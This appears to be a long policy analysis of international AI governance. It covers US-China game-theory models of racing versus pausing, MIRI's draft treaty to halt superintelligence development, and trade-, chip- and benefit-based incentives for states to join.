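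Their analysis also suggests that stricter technology can make states less willing to join. If the processors only report violations, a rival can quickly resume its own development, and a cheater's chance of winning stays close to 50%. If the processors block violations, a country that found a way around them might gain a much larger lead, because its rival's chips would still be restricted.

### The case that restraint needs only trust

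In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, is not a prisoners' dilemma. They start from the beliefs of people who want the United States to race, namely that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. They do not defend these beliefs, but conclude that anyone who holds them should be afraid of racing.

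If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear-armed rival, that rival might attack data centres before the project was finished. A system that powerful would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and racing leaves less time to prevent that. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would gain enormous power over everyone else in their country. Katzke and Futerman think this could end American democracy, which supporters of a race usually want to protect.

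They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Each country's best choice is to hold back if the other does and to race if the other does. In their example, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that puts the chance of restraint by the other at *r* should hold back if

10*r* ≥ 2*r* + 1 × (1 − *r*),

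or *r* ≥ 1/9. An 11% chance is enough, which is why they think verification could be far from perfect and still work.

Two countries that would both prefer to avoid a race can still enter one out of fear. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is close to building superintelligence and sees a 10% risk of losing control of it. The United States also sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead if it holds back, which it considers equally disastrous. It therefore builds the system, although it would have stopped if it had trusted China more.

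In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each country. Their sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, adds that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that others can verify and independently audit. An essay in Fortune (2026) likewise compares AI competition to a stag hunt, in which the prize includes trade and the prevention of dangerous mistakes.

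*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) comes closer to Gan's starting point. It first models the United States and China as playing a prisoners' dilemma once. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant outcome is that they sabotage each other.

### The assumptions that divide the two views

The central disagreement is about what a country gains by racing while its rival pauses. In Gan's example, it gets 3.2 by racing and 2.5 by pausing too, so it wants to cheat even if it fully trusts its rival. In Katzke and Futerman's, it gets 2 by racing and 10 by pausing too, so it would race only out of fear that its rival will.

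Modest changes to Gan's inputs would turn one game into the other. He puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% when one country advances alone. If it were above 34%, advancing alone would be worth less than 2.5, and the game would become a trust dilemma. The value of control matters as much. Gan sets it at 4, and if it were below 2, pausing would be better whatever the other country did. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments seek security and not dominance, which amounts to placing a low value on controlling others. A government that wanted dominance for its own sake would not be in their trust dilemma.

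President Trump's public statements fit that assumption poorly. He has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins", according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). But he may say this partly to strengthen his bargaining position, and a government can also want to lead because it fears what a rival would do with the technology.

Even in a trust dilemma, a country may still need to be quite sure of the other's restraint before it holds back. Suppose the risk in Gan's example is 40% whether one country races or both do. Racing alone is then worth 2.2, and waiting while the other races is worth 0.4. Each country would have to be at least 67% sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself, compared with 11% in Katzke and Futerman's example. Their figure is lower because they give mutual restraint a very high value.

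With enough monitoring, the prisoners' dilemma in Gan's model becomes a trust dilemma, which is the game Katzke and Futerman start with. Each country then does best to obey the agreement if its rival obeys, but still does best to race if its rival races. So in Gan's model, too, both countries could sign a workable agreement and then race because each expects the other to.

Katzke and Futerman also disagree with many officials about how much a rival could hide. They expect a superintelligence project to need huge data centres that satellites can see, and to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. They concede that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less compute. But satellite images don't show what a data centre's chips are doing. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, told Fox News in September 2026 that "we don't have trust and we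 can't verify", the Associated Press reported. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts the lack of trust but argues that a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes could work without trust. Sacks's objection rules out a pact only if a government requires near-certain detection. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating, though the United States would still be exposed if China cheated anyway.

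The two approaches seem to conflict on close races, but both claims can be true. An article in Lawfare argues that a truce makes more sense when the race is closer, because it preserves the balance of power. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than either country would pay for. A leader that is less sure of winning has more reason to want an agreement, as Aarne and Petrie's formula implies, but it also has less time to react if its rival breaks one. If monitoring cost half as much, the required window would fall to 3.45 months, and even these two closely matched countries could begin a pause.

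## The draft agreement to halt the path to superintelligence

In November 2025, the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, one of the few proposals for a pause written in treaty language. The drafters fear that superintelligence built with present methods could cause human extinction, and they want to stop its development until it can proceed safely. Their fifteen articles show in detail what a halt would require of a reluctant state and what the state would get in return.

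### What members would have to do

The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3, a model near the leading edge in mid-2025. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded this limit by then. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations. New runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval.

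Members would have 120 days to bring every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities under continuous monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their maximum speed in low-precision arithmetic, they perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. An unmonitored cluster of that size would therefore reach the approval threshold in

10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 632,000 seconds,

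or about a week, and the ban threshold in two years.

Better algorithms would weaken these limits. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. If that continued, a capability that took 10²⁴ operations at the start of the agreement would take 10²² after about four years, and sixteen unmonitored chips could then reach it in a week. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI and into more efficient AI chips. The head of the agreement's technical body could tighten the thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the change would need approval from an Executive Council, so most members would be accepting duties that others could later make stricter.

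The United States and China would be the council's first members. The council would act only by consensus, either country could veto the technical body's decisions, and the two could amend the agreement without the other members' consent. Any training run between the two thresholds in any member country, such as one for a mid-sized language model, would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, who would first check the training code.

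Another version of the text spreads this power more widely. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* gives the council 15 seats and lets it decide by majority. The draft appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for a halt. An international agency reviews training runs, and a run may go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days. Amendments need every party's acceptance.

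Small states would probably find the If Anyone Builds It version easier to accept, while the United States and China would prefer the November draft, in which nobody can outvote them. But their vetoes weaken enforcement. Under the November draft, a challenge inspection, meaning a short-notice visit to a suspected site, needs the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the If Anyone Builds It version, a majority could order one.

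### What the draft offers and threatens

In a separate post about countries that stay out of the agreement, MIRI suggests further inducements and penalties. The table covers these and the November draft.

| Provision | Content | Effect on a reluctant state |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Members may run existing models and develop specialised AI | Lowers compliance cost |
| Ownership of chips | Owners keep their chips, and governments may offer to buy them or subsidise electricity | Lowers compliance cost, mainly for companies |
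| Sensitive sites | Foreign inspectors get less physical access to them | Lowers compliance cost |
| Budget | Council members pay for the coalition's regular budget | Lowers compliance cost for all other members |
| Shared computing and technical aid | Members may use the coalition's clusters, and poorer ones get help | Side payment |
| Security | The drafters mention it as a possible benefit, but no article provides it | Possible side payment |
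| Chip trade | Members may normally buy AI chips from one another, and outsiders may not | Worsens outside payoff |
| Bans on outsiders' AI services | Members may refuse to import them | Worsens outside payoff |
| Protective actions | Members may sabotage, seize or attack forbidden projects | Worsens outside payoff, but also threatens members |
| Withdrawal | A member must give 12 months' notice and give up its large chip clusters | Makes leaving worse, and so makes joining riskier |

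The permitted uses do the most to make the burden of compliance acceptable. Companies could go on selling access to existing models, and the technical body could allow training runs even above 10²⁴ operations for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. But permission to keep selling access rests on a judgement from August 2025 that running the models of the time would not bring superintelligence much closer. The drafters warn that if later models could automate much of AI research, an agreement would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. Compliance may therefore cost more the longer governments wait.

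Letting owners keep their chips also makes the agreement less secure, because a state that broke it could quickly resume development. If members dismantled their chips and chip factories instead, that state might need a decade or more to rebuild. The drafters accepted the risk of a quick restart to preserve the benefits of existing AI.

The draft agreement describes access to chips as a positive incentive to join, but for most countries it works more like a sanction. These countries can already buy AI chips, so they would keep that access by joining and lose it by staying out. Unlike a payment, keeping access would not leave them better off than they are today.

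China is a partial exception, because American export controls already deny it the most advanced chips. Under the draft, the technical body would normally approve chip sales between members, but the United States would not have to sell. Sales of chip-making equipment would need the council's consensus, so the United States could keep blocking them. The draft also restricts research into better ways of making AI chips. China might therefore gain better access to foreign chips but lose much of its chance to catch up in making its own. This would give its leaders another reason to think the deal would keep China permanently in second place.

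The missing security guarantee matters because Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in exchange for security assurances, and Russia later invaded it. A state that gives up a potential military advantage would want more than a hint that others might protect it.

### What outsiders could do

A state that stayed out could try to build superintelligence itself, but MIRI also describes less direct threats. AI companies outside the coalition would not bear the cost of monitoring, so they could undercut companies inside it. Companies in countries still deciding whether to join would then have a reason to lobby against membership. Companies outside could also earn large profits by pushing AI development close to the point of danger, while the rest of the world shared the risk.

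Outsiders could recruit researchers too. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and a much smaller group is critical. David Luan, then head of an Amazon research laboratory, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget to develop a frontier model. A country that attracted a few dozen of them could gain a great deal, and their home countries would lose the same expertise. But a group this small is easier to track.

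The draft forbids members to fund, host, teach or otherwise help prohibited research anywhere. MIRI wants researchers to know that they risk arrest even if they move to a non-member country. It also proposes paying for safer jobs for these researchers, which would make them more expensive to recruit for prohibited research. From 1994, an international centre similarly helped keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work.

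Members could also cheat by moving forbidden research to a non-member country without inspectors. The coalition would have to monitor even harmless outsiders. This would be most expensive at the start, when few members shared the cost and many countries remained outside. Small states would be especially reluctant to help pay, so MIRI expects the founders to cover most of the early cost. Membership would become more attractive as the coalition grew, as it did with the ozone treaty's trade restrictions.

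The coalition's main defence is to deny outsiders chips. This would work well against the largest training runs, but less well against smaller ones that still exceed the ban's limit. By the drafters' figures, 1,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in under 12 days. At that rate, a run a hundred times larger would take more than three years.

An outsider's existing chips would also wear out. If half of them failed every two years (an invented rate) and it could not replace them, its computing power would fall by 29% a year. To compensate, its researchers would have to make training about 1.4 times as efficient each year, which is less than half the historical factor of three. MIRI expects a country with few chips to need many years to overcome the coalition's advantage through more efficient training. This is plausible, since the historical rate came from an industry with far more money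 and computing power. But the halt might last for decades, which could give such a country enough time to catch up.

### Could the coalition bring in nearly everyone else?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* claims that a coalition including the United States and China "would likely be able to attract nearly all other states". This is reasonable to expect of countries that neither make AI chips nor train frontier models, because they would give up little by joining and could lose both their chip supply and trade with the two largest economies by refusing. In the shipping vote, American threats gave small states a reason not to support the rules. Under this agreement, both great powers would be on the same side, so a state that stayed out would have no comparably powerful protector.

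The claim is less secure for the countries that supply the chip industry. Besides TSMC in Taiwan, the drafters point to the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. South Korean and American companies dominate the memory these chips need. The United States and China could not deny chips to outsiders without help from Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, whose companies would lose some sales as a result. The coalition would also find these suppliers hard to punish, because it depends on their products. For Taiwan, the drafters suggest copying the arrangement used for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty but accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

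A few states might hold out despite any pressure. MIRI cites sanctions on North Korea and sabotage against Iran as examples of how the world can respond. But North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions. India and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, also built them, and Israel, another non-member, almost certainly has them. MIRI says adherence to an AI agreement should ideally be at least as good as adherence to the NPT. But by MIRI's own reasoning, NPT-level adherence would not be enough, because it considers a single superintelligence built by any country a threat to everyone.

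The claim also assumes that the two states with the most to lose have already consented, which is the hardest step. The drafters expect that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A halt by both countries would probably last a couple of years before another developer caught up, unless the two governments stopped others from continuing. They would therefore have to give up their lead before knowing whether they could bring in other states.

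In return, the draft offers them power over the agreement and little else. It acknowledges that the United States would give up its technological lead, companies and financial markets would suffer, and verification might expose secrets. The drafters rely instead on the benefit side of the participation condition, arguing that a government that saw even a 10% chance of human extinction should consider these costs worth bearing. They concede that in mid-2025 neither government was concerned enough to agree.

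The proposal outlines a phased path to make starting easier. The United States and China would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips. In the second stage, they would exchange confidential information about their most consequential systems and notify each other of large training runs. The third stage would be for negotiating the limits and testing verification, and the limits would take effect in the fourth. The first two stages would be a small burden compared with the halt, so agreeing to them would be weak evidence that a government would accept the rest.

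### Coercion and sovereignty

The draft's protective actions range from cyberattacks on AI projects to military strikes on data centres. Under its definitions, unauthorised training above the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. A state that never joined could therefore be attacked for training a model with 2 × 10²⁴ operations, fewer than DeepSeek-V3 required.

The obvious objection is that this is coercion. The drafters reply that states already use force against weapons programmes they fear, and that stating the conditions openly strengthens deterrence and limits abuse. Except in emergencies, a member would first have to try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. Any action would have to be proportionate and end once the danger had passed, and the attacker could not use it to seize territory or change a government.

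These limits would protect most states poorly against the two strongest, the United States and China. The council reviews each protective action, but it needs consensus to reach a finding, so either country could block criticism of its own attack. Either could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. The other country would then have to act alone against a nuclear power or resume its own development. In the version from *If Anyone Builds It*, a majority of the council could condemn either country.

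The threat of force might also undermine the consent it was meant to produce. The drafters rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but lawyers dispute how far that right allows pre-emptive attacks. If the threat violated the Charter, a state that joined because of it could argue that its consent was void.

In response to concerns about sovereignty, the drafters say the agreement centralises only what it must. Data centres can stay in private hands, governments keep their own intelligence services, and nuclear inspections are a precedent for foreign monitoring. These points are more reassuring for the United States and China than for members that have no vote on amendments. Some critics also fear that governments would use chip tracking and supervision of researchers to control their own citizens. The drafters acknowledge this risk but consider it smaller than the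 danger that between one and ten people end up controlling a superintelligence.

### Permanence, time limits and exit

The draft has no end date. Its authors say that nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligence safe, and that leaders could always end a long halt early. They suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a multi-year record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend) and experts agree that the methods work. But the United States and China would both have to consent, so either country could prolong the halt for as long as it wished.

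A member could withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests, a condition common in arms control treaties. During the notice period, it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Even after leaving, it could face protective actions. The drafters found no close precedent for such demanding exit terms.

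These terms discourage members from leaving, but they also discourage states from joining. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that the danger is real. If it is, membership is worth a net 2 a year, and if not, membership costs a net 3 a year. The government will learn the truth after two years. (The numbers are invented.) If it has to stay for ten years, it expects

½ × 20 − ½ × 30 = −5,

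so it refuses to join. If it can leave freely after two years, it expects

½ × 20 − ½ × 6 = 7,

so it joins. If leaving means surrendering chips and equipment worth more than 14, it again prefers to stay out.

Finke cites research by Koremenos and Nau (2010) on withdrawal clauses as an inducement to join. He recommends four months' notice on the assumption that members cannot reliably predict or prevent an outsider's build-up. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

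President George W. Bush gave a similar reason for leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with Moscow in 2002. He said it stopped the United States from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue-state missile attacks". A member of an AI agreement might likewise leave because of a threat from a third country.

In Finke's test case, a country outside the agreement might finish a frontier data centre in about four months. Under the MIRI team's draft, a member that gave notice when construction began would still be bound for eight months after the data centre was ready, and would have to give up its own clusters in the meantime. A government could accept such a long notice period only if it trusted the coalition to use sanctions, sabotage or force to stop the outsider.

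Finke proposes a five-year agreement rather than an indefinite halt. During that time, a new organisation would work out relaxation conditions, the circumstances in which the ceiling should rise. If the members could not agree on these conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. He found no earlier treaty in his survey that specified conditions for ending the whole agreement. Most dealt only with a member leaving early.

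Governments would want the conditions for relaxing the limits to track the real danger, but also to be easy to verify and to leave national decisions in their own hands. A fixed date is easy to verify but doesn't depend on the danger. A council of experts could judge the danger better, but a government might weigh unemployment against the risk of rogue AI differently from the experts, and would be less willing to join if it were bound by their judgement. If the condition were a period without AI incidents, a state that wanted to keep its rivals restrained could stage an incident. If the limits were relaxed only once a joint international AI project had been created, and the project had to include a certain country, that country could keep the limits in force by refusing to take part.

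A five-year term has its own weaknesses. It is much longer than the 18.9 months a pause can last in Gan's main example. Developers who expected it to lapse could spend the final years preparing to race, and opponents would know exactly when to lobby against renewal. But it limits what a government can lose by joining. Under Finke's proposal, the halt ends after five years unless the members agree to continue it, whereas under the MIRI team's draft it continues until both the United States and China agree to relax it.

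## Proposals that use market access, chips and shared benefits

A halt would demand a great deal of any state that can build frontier AI. Milder proposals would let development continue under common safety rules and use trade to bring in states behind the frontier. These states would mainly have to regulate their companies and data centres, which would be much less of a burden than complying with a halt. If they stayed out, they could lose their supply of AI chips or their foreign customers.

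### Certifying governments instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries, much as existing bodies check how governments oversee airlines and banks. A company that wanted to train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, the level at which MIRI's draft would ban training, would only need a licence from its own government. The organization would check whether that government's rules meet the agreed minimum and whether its regulators enforce them, but would not audit the company itself. If the government fell short on either, the country would not be certified. Certified states would then use their own laws to keep out products that rely on AI from that country, and could stop selling it AI chips.

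Since foreign auditors would not enter the laboratories, a country with advanced companies would expose fewer secrets. But other states would have to trust its regulators, which would be difficult in China's case. Setting some standards would also require knowledge that companies do not publish. A sensible compute threshold, for instance, depends on how efficient the best training methods are.

Poorer countries could ask the organization to monitor companies on their behalf, which would save them the cost of building an agency. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) gives similar help. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials.

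The plan covers only civilian AI, not governments' military and intelligence projects. It might not need a treaty, because each state would restrict trade under its own laws. Governments would then avoid a difficult ratification but take on no binding duty under international law.

### Precedents in aviation and finance

ICAO cannot ground an airline, so it relies on national regulators to enforce its standards. If the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that a country's oversight falls short of ICAO standards, it can keep that country's airlines out of the United States. China and the European Union have related rules. The FAA downgraded Mexico's rating in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until the agency restored it in September 2023.

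The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded to fight money laundering, reviews countries' laws and enforcement and publishes lists of countries with weak controls. The share of countries complying with its 40 recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Trager and his colleagues caution that trends in money laundering are hard to measure, so better compliance may not mean a large drop in crime.

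These bodies have been most successful with countries that need access to larger markets. In 2025, the task force's blacklist consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist the country.

AI is also harder to regulate than aviation. The great powers all want fewer plane crashes, but Trager and colleagues expect them to disagree about AI and to suspect one another of using audits to spy. Officials can see an aircraft when it lands, but customs officers cannot tell from a new drug or car whether an uncertified model helped design it. Importers would therefore need to keep a paper trail, as sellers of certified timber do.

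### Making members enforce the rules

Sanctions often fail because each state leaves the others to bear the cost. Trager and his colleagues suggest certifying only states whose own laws restrict trade with uncertified countries. A state that kept trading with an uncertified country would lose its own certificate.

In a hypothetical example, ten certified states each earn 1 from trade with every other member. A member that refuses to cut off an outsider loses its trade with the other nine, so it will cut the outsider off unless that trade is worth more than 9. But if four members refuse together, they can still trade with one another, and each loses only 6. An outsider whose trade is worth 7 to each of the four could therefore break up the group.

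In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack think that a few major players could start the regime and let their trade rules draw in the rest. They accept that a key state's departure could lead others to leave, weakening or ending the arrangement. The United States and China are among the few countries that matter greatly to many others. Using trade rules to draw in other states is plausible if the founders include at least one of these two, since a group with neither would find it very hard to refuse their AI products.

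An uncertified country could also challenge the restrictions at the World Trade Organization. Trager and his colleagues expect the exceptions for safety and national security to cover the restrictions if they reduce the risk and no milder measure would work as well.

### Chips in return for safeguards

Chips are easier to control than products that use AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article III of that treaty forbids members to export nuclear material or processing equipment to countries that do not accept international safeguards on the material. Under the chips agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that a new International AI Agency had found to meet its safety standards.

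A country that wanted the chips would have to track them and regulate any company that trained frontier models. In time, those companies might have to submit a risk assessment before each large training run, protect their models from theft and let outsiders test them before release. The agency would monitor compliance remotely at first and might later inspect data centres.

Only a few governments would have to enforce the agreement, because the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea control the supply chain for advanced AI chips. Many steps in that chain each depend on one to three companies, whereas each item on the international control list for nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The restrictions would affect little other trade, since only about one chip in 400,000 is an advanced AI chip.

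Belfield would introduce the system in four phases:

1. Chip companies record each sale in a register, which could start with reports from only six firms.
2. Every holder of a chip becomes responsible for it, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips, such as a way to verify their location.
4. Members stop selling to countries outside the agreement.

The suppliers could complete the first three phases without the buyers' consent, and buyers would have time to set up regulators before the fourth.

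Chips also suit a treaty because they go out of date within a few years. A country that broke the rules could keep its old chips but would miss the next generation, so suppliers would have something to withhold. One proposed security feature would go further by requiring a chip to have a regularly renewed digital permit, without which it would slow down or stop. This would help with the deterrence condition, but buyers would have to trust the supplier not to withhold the permit in an unrelated dispute. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, which the company denied.

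Belfield acknowledges that the agreement would encourage smuggling, rival chip industries and training methods that need less compute. Like the NPT, it would divide countries into those allowed to have a dangerous technology and those that are not. He expects large buyers without strong AI regulation, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, to resent this.

The agreement would also put far more pressure on buyers than on the United States. If American rules fell below the agency's standards, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea would be supposed to stop supplying the country they rely on for defence.

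### How strong the chip leverage is in 2026

In 2024, Belfield expected the United States and its allies to keep tightening their export controls. American policy has been less consistent. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries and allowed larger sales to companies that met security standards. The Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply, and began negotiating with individual countries instead. In November 2025, it approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to each of two companies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia. A month later, Trump said that Nvidia could sell its older but still powerful H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

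The two Gulf companies had to accept security and reporting requirements, which suggests that buyers will accept conditions in return for chips. But the conditions did not require the companies' governments to regulate frontier AI. If Washington sells chips in return for investment or a share of the revenue, it has less to offer in return for safeguards.

The suppliers' leverage also depends on whether a buyer can go elsewhere. Suppose a country would lose 10 if it had no advanced chips, and safeguards would cost it 7. If another source could replace a share *s* of its supply, the country accepts the safeguards only if

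10 × (1 − *s*) ≥ 7,

or *s* ≤ 30%. (The numbers are invented, and they assume that each chip is equally valuable.)

For most large buyers, *s* is probably still low, because Huawei makes far less AI compute than Nvidia and Chinese companies want more chips than they can get. But even Huawei's output is large compared with what a small country needs. Beijing could supply a few friendly governments if it was willing to leave its own companies with less, and smugglers could supply them too. The threat to withhold chips is therefore strongest against countries that want very large data centres, which are also the countries where an unregulated developer could do the most harm.

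### Shared benefits as a side payment

Withholding chips punishes countries that stay out, but members could also reward those that join. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and Clare, 2025), a report for the research institute the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines the options. GovAI defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and accelerate international access to AI's economic or broader benefits. In their summary, Clare and colleagues describe three approaches: sharing resources such as compute, sharing access to AI systems, and sharing profits. The earlier paper *Ways Forward for Global AI Benefit Sharing* used much the same categories.

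Sharing compute would be expensive. At 2025 prices of about $31,000 per chip, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100s would cost about $310 million, before buildings and electricity. Giving that many to each of ten countries would cost about three-quarters of what donors have paid into the ozone fund since 1991. Recipients would have the chips in hand, which would make the payment credible but also hard to take back. Sharing compute would also spread the most capability, since 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in little more than a day.

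States may use shared technology in ways the supplier did not intend. India, for example, made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

Access to models is much cheaper to provide. A 2025 version of Belfield's paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a US-led project that would either serve users in all participating countries from a central system or transfer the model to a licensed organization in each country. With central access, the provider could block dangerous requests and cut off a country that broke the treaty, but the country would have to trust the provider not to cut it off for other reasons. A local copy would give the country more control, but thieves would have more places to steal the model from. Either way, the benefit might be small, because people in most countries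 can already buy access to leading models or download open ones that are only a few months behind.

Money spreads no dangerous capability directly, but a share of AI profits would be an uncertain payment. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, mention the Windfall Clause, under which companies would promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinary profits. Suppose the leading companies together promise 10% of their annual profits above $500 billion, and there is a 20% chance that those profits reach $1 trillion. The expected payment is

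20% × 10% × $500 billion = $10 billion a year,

or $100 million for each of 100 countries. If a treaty slowed AI so much that the chance fell to 2%, each country could expect only $10 million. (These numbers are invented.) A strict treaty would therefore shrink the profits meant to pay for it. Payments from government budgets would avoid this problem, but legislatures would have to approve them.

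A benefit must also depend on membership if it is to persuade states to join. GovAI lists economic development and technological self-determination among the usual reasons for benefit sharing, and both apply equally to countries outside a treaty. If donors helped every country for these reasons, none would need to join to get the help. Wiaterek and Snoeij add that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. If each offered cheap AI to win allies, developing countries could do well without accepting any safety rules.

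Belfield notes that many benefit-sharing agreements resemble deals. Under the Nagoya Protocol, for example, developing countries receive benefits in return for access to their plants and other genetic resources. Most developing countries have less to offer in an AI treaty, because they have no frontier developers to restrain. They could promise not to host unregulated data centres, and that promise might become valuable once the main producers had accepted limits. Until then, donors would have little strategic reason to pay them much.

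### Duties that depend on test results

A state might also be more willing to join a treaty if the most expensive duty took effect only once there was evidence of danger. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, call this a conditional treaty. Developers above a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their security and management, and government AI safety institutes would test their models periodically during training. If the institutes found a model posed an unacceptable risk, the member states would have to make its developer pause work on it.

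This is a form of phasing in which test results, and not a date, trigger the next duty. It could win over a government that doubts the danger. Suppose a government sees a 30% chance that the next generation of AI will be dangerous. A pause would cost it 20 and bring a benefit of 30 if the danger is real, but no benefit otherwise. Compared with staying out, an immediate pause is worth

0.3 × 30 − 20 = −11,

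so the government refuses. If audits cost 2 and the tests are always right, the conditional treaty is worth

0.3 × (30 − 20) − 2 = 1,

so it joins. Now suppose the tests catch only 80% of dangerous models and wrongly stop 10% of harmless ones. The treaty is then worth

0.3 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.7 × 0.1 × 20 − 2 = −1,

and the government refuses again. (All of these numbers are invented.)

Current tests are still unreliable. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes in the wording of a question can significantly change a model's results, and that Britain's AI safety institute has said its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The burden on a leading state would therefore depend heavily on who had to prove what. Institutes would seldom order a pause if they had to prove that a model was dangerous, whereas requiring developers to prove safety would amount to a halt, because nobody can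 currently do so. The proposal is somewhat unclear on this point. It says that the institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but it requires a pause only when they determine that it does.

The treaty might also burden the leading country most. Its models would normally be the first to reach a dangerous level, so its companies would have to pause while a rival's less capable models passed the same tests. Members could prevent this by agreeing that all frontier developers must pause if any one model fails. But the rival would then have to pause because of another country's model, and might suspect that the leader had arranged the failure.

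Each institute would probably get full access only to models from its own country, so members would have to rely on one another's findings. A government would be most tempted to influence its institute when it had the most to lose from a pause, for example when one of its companies was about to release a model far ahead of competing models.

Scholefield and her colleagues think trade and benefit sharing are the most promising incentives to join, but they say the treaty could be effective only if it includes the United States and China.

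### Which states these offers would move

| State | What it could lose by staying out | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Countries that mainly buy chips and AI services | Most of their supply | Join if the administrative burden is small |
| Gulf states with large data-centre plans | The chips those plans depend on | Bargain hard, and look for other suppliers |
| Chip-making states | Access to the other suppliers' products | Follow the United States, whose protection most of them need |
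| China | Little, because it cannot freely buy the best chips now | Join only for something new |
| United States | Some foreign sales | Stay out, or threaten those who enforce the rules |

*These are judgements based on each state's position, not on statements by its government.*

Trade incentives would thus work best on states whose compliance costs are fairly low. Losing access to other countries' markets would probably not be enough to make the United States or China accept strict limits.

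### What a leading state might accept

The most obvious offer to China is looser chip export controls. This would be an unusual side payment, because American companies would earn money by selling the chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025. Selling China the equivalent of another million would have increased its compute by half and brought in about $31 billion at 2025 prices.

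The American objection is that China would keep the chips if the treaty failed. The extra compute would also make cheating harder to deter, and in Gan's model a pause cannot begin if the two countries have equal compute. A transfer of chips large enough to win China's consent could therefore make the treaty impossible to enforce.

Washington could reduce this risk by offering compute it could take back. Chinese companies could rent chips in monitored data centres abroad, or buy chips with the networking limits Belfield describes, which would make it hard to link them into a cluster for frontier training. Either offer would be worth less to China than unrestricted chips, and would make China more dependent on the United States, which Chinese leaders have spent years trying to avoid.

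Other countries have less to offer the United States. They could reserve a seat for it on the certifying body's board, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. They could also open their markets. Scholefield and her colleagues cite the GovAI report's suggestion that leading states might support benefit sharing to increase their share of the world market. But American companies already sell AI almost everywhere, so neither offer is likely to outweigh limits on their main products.

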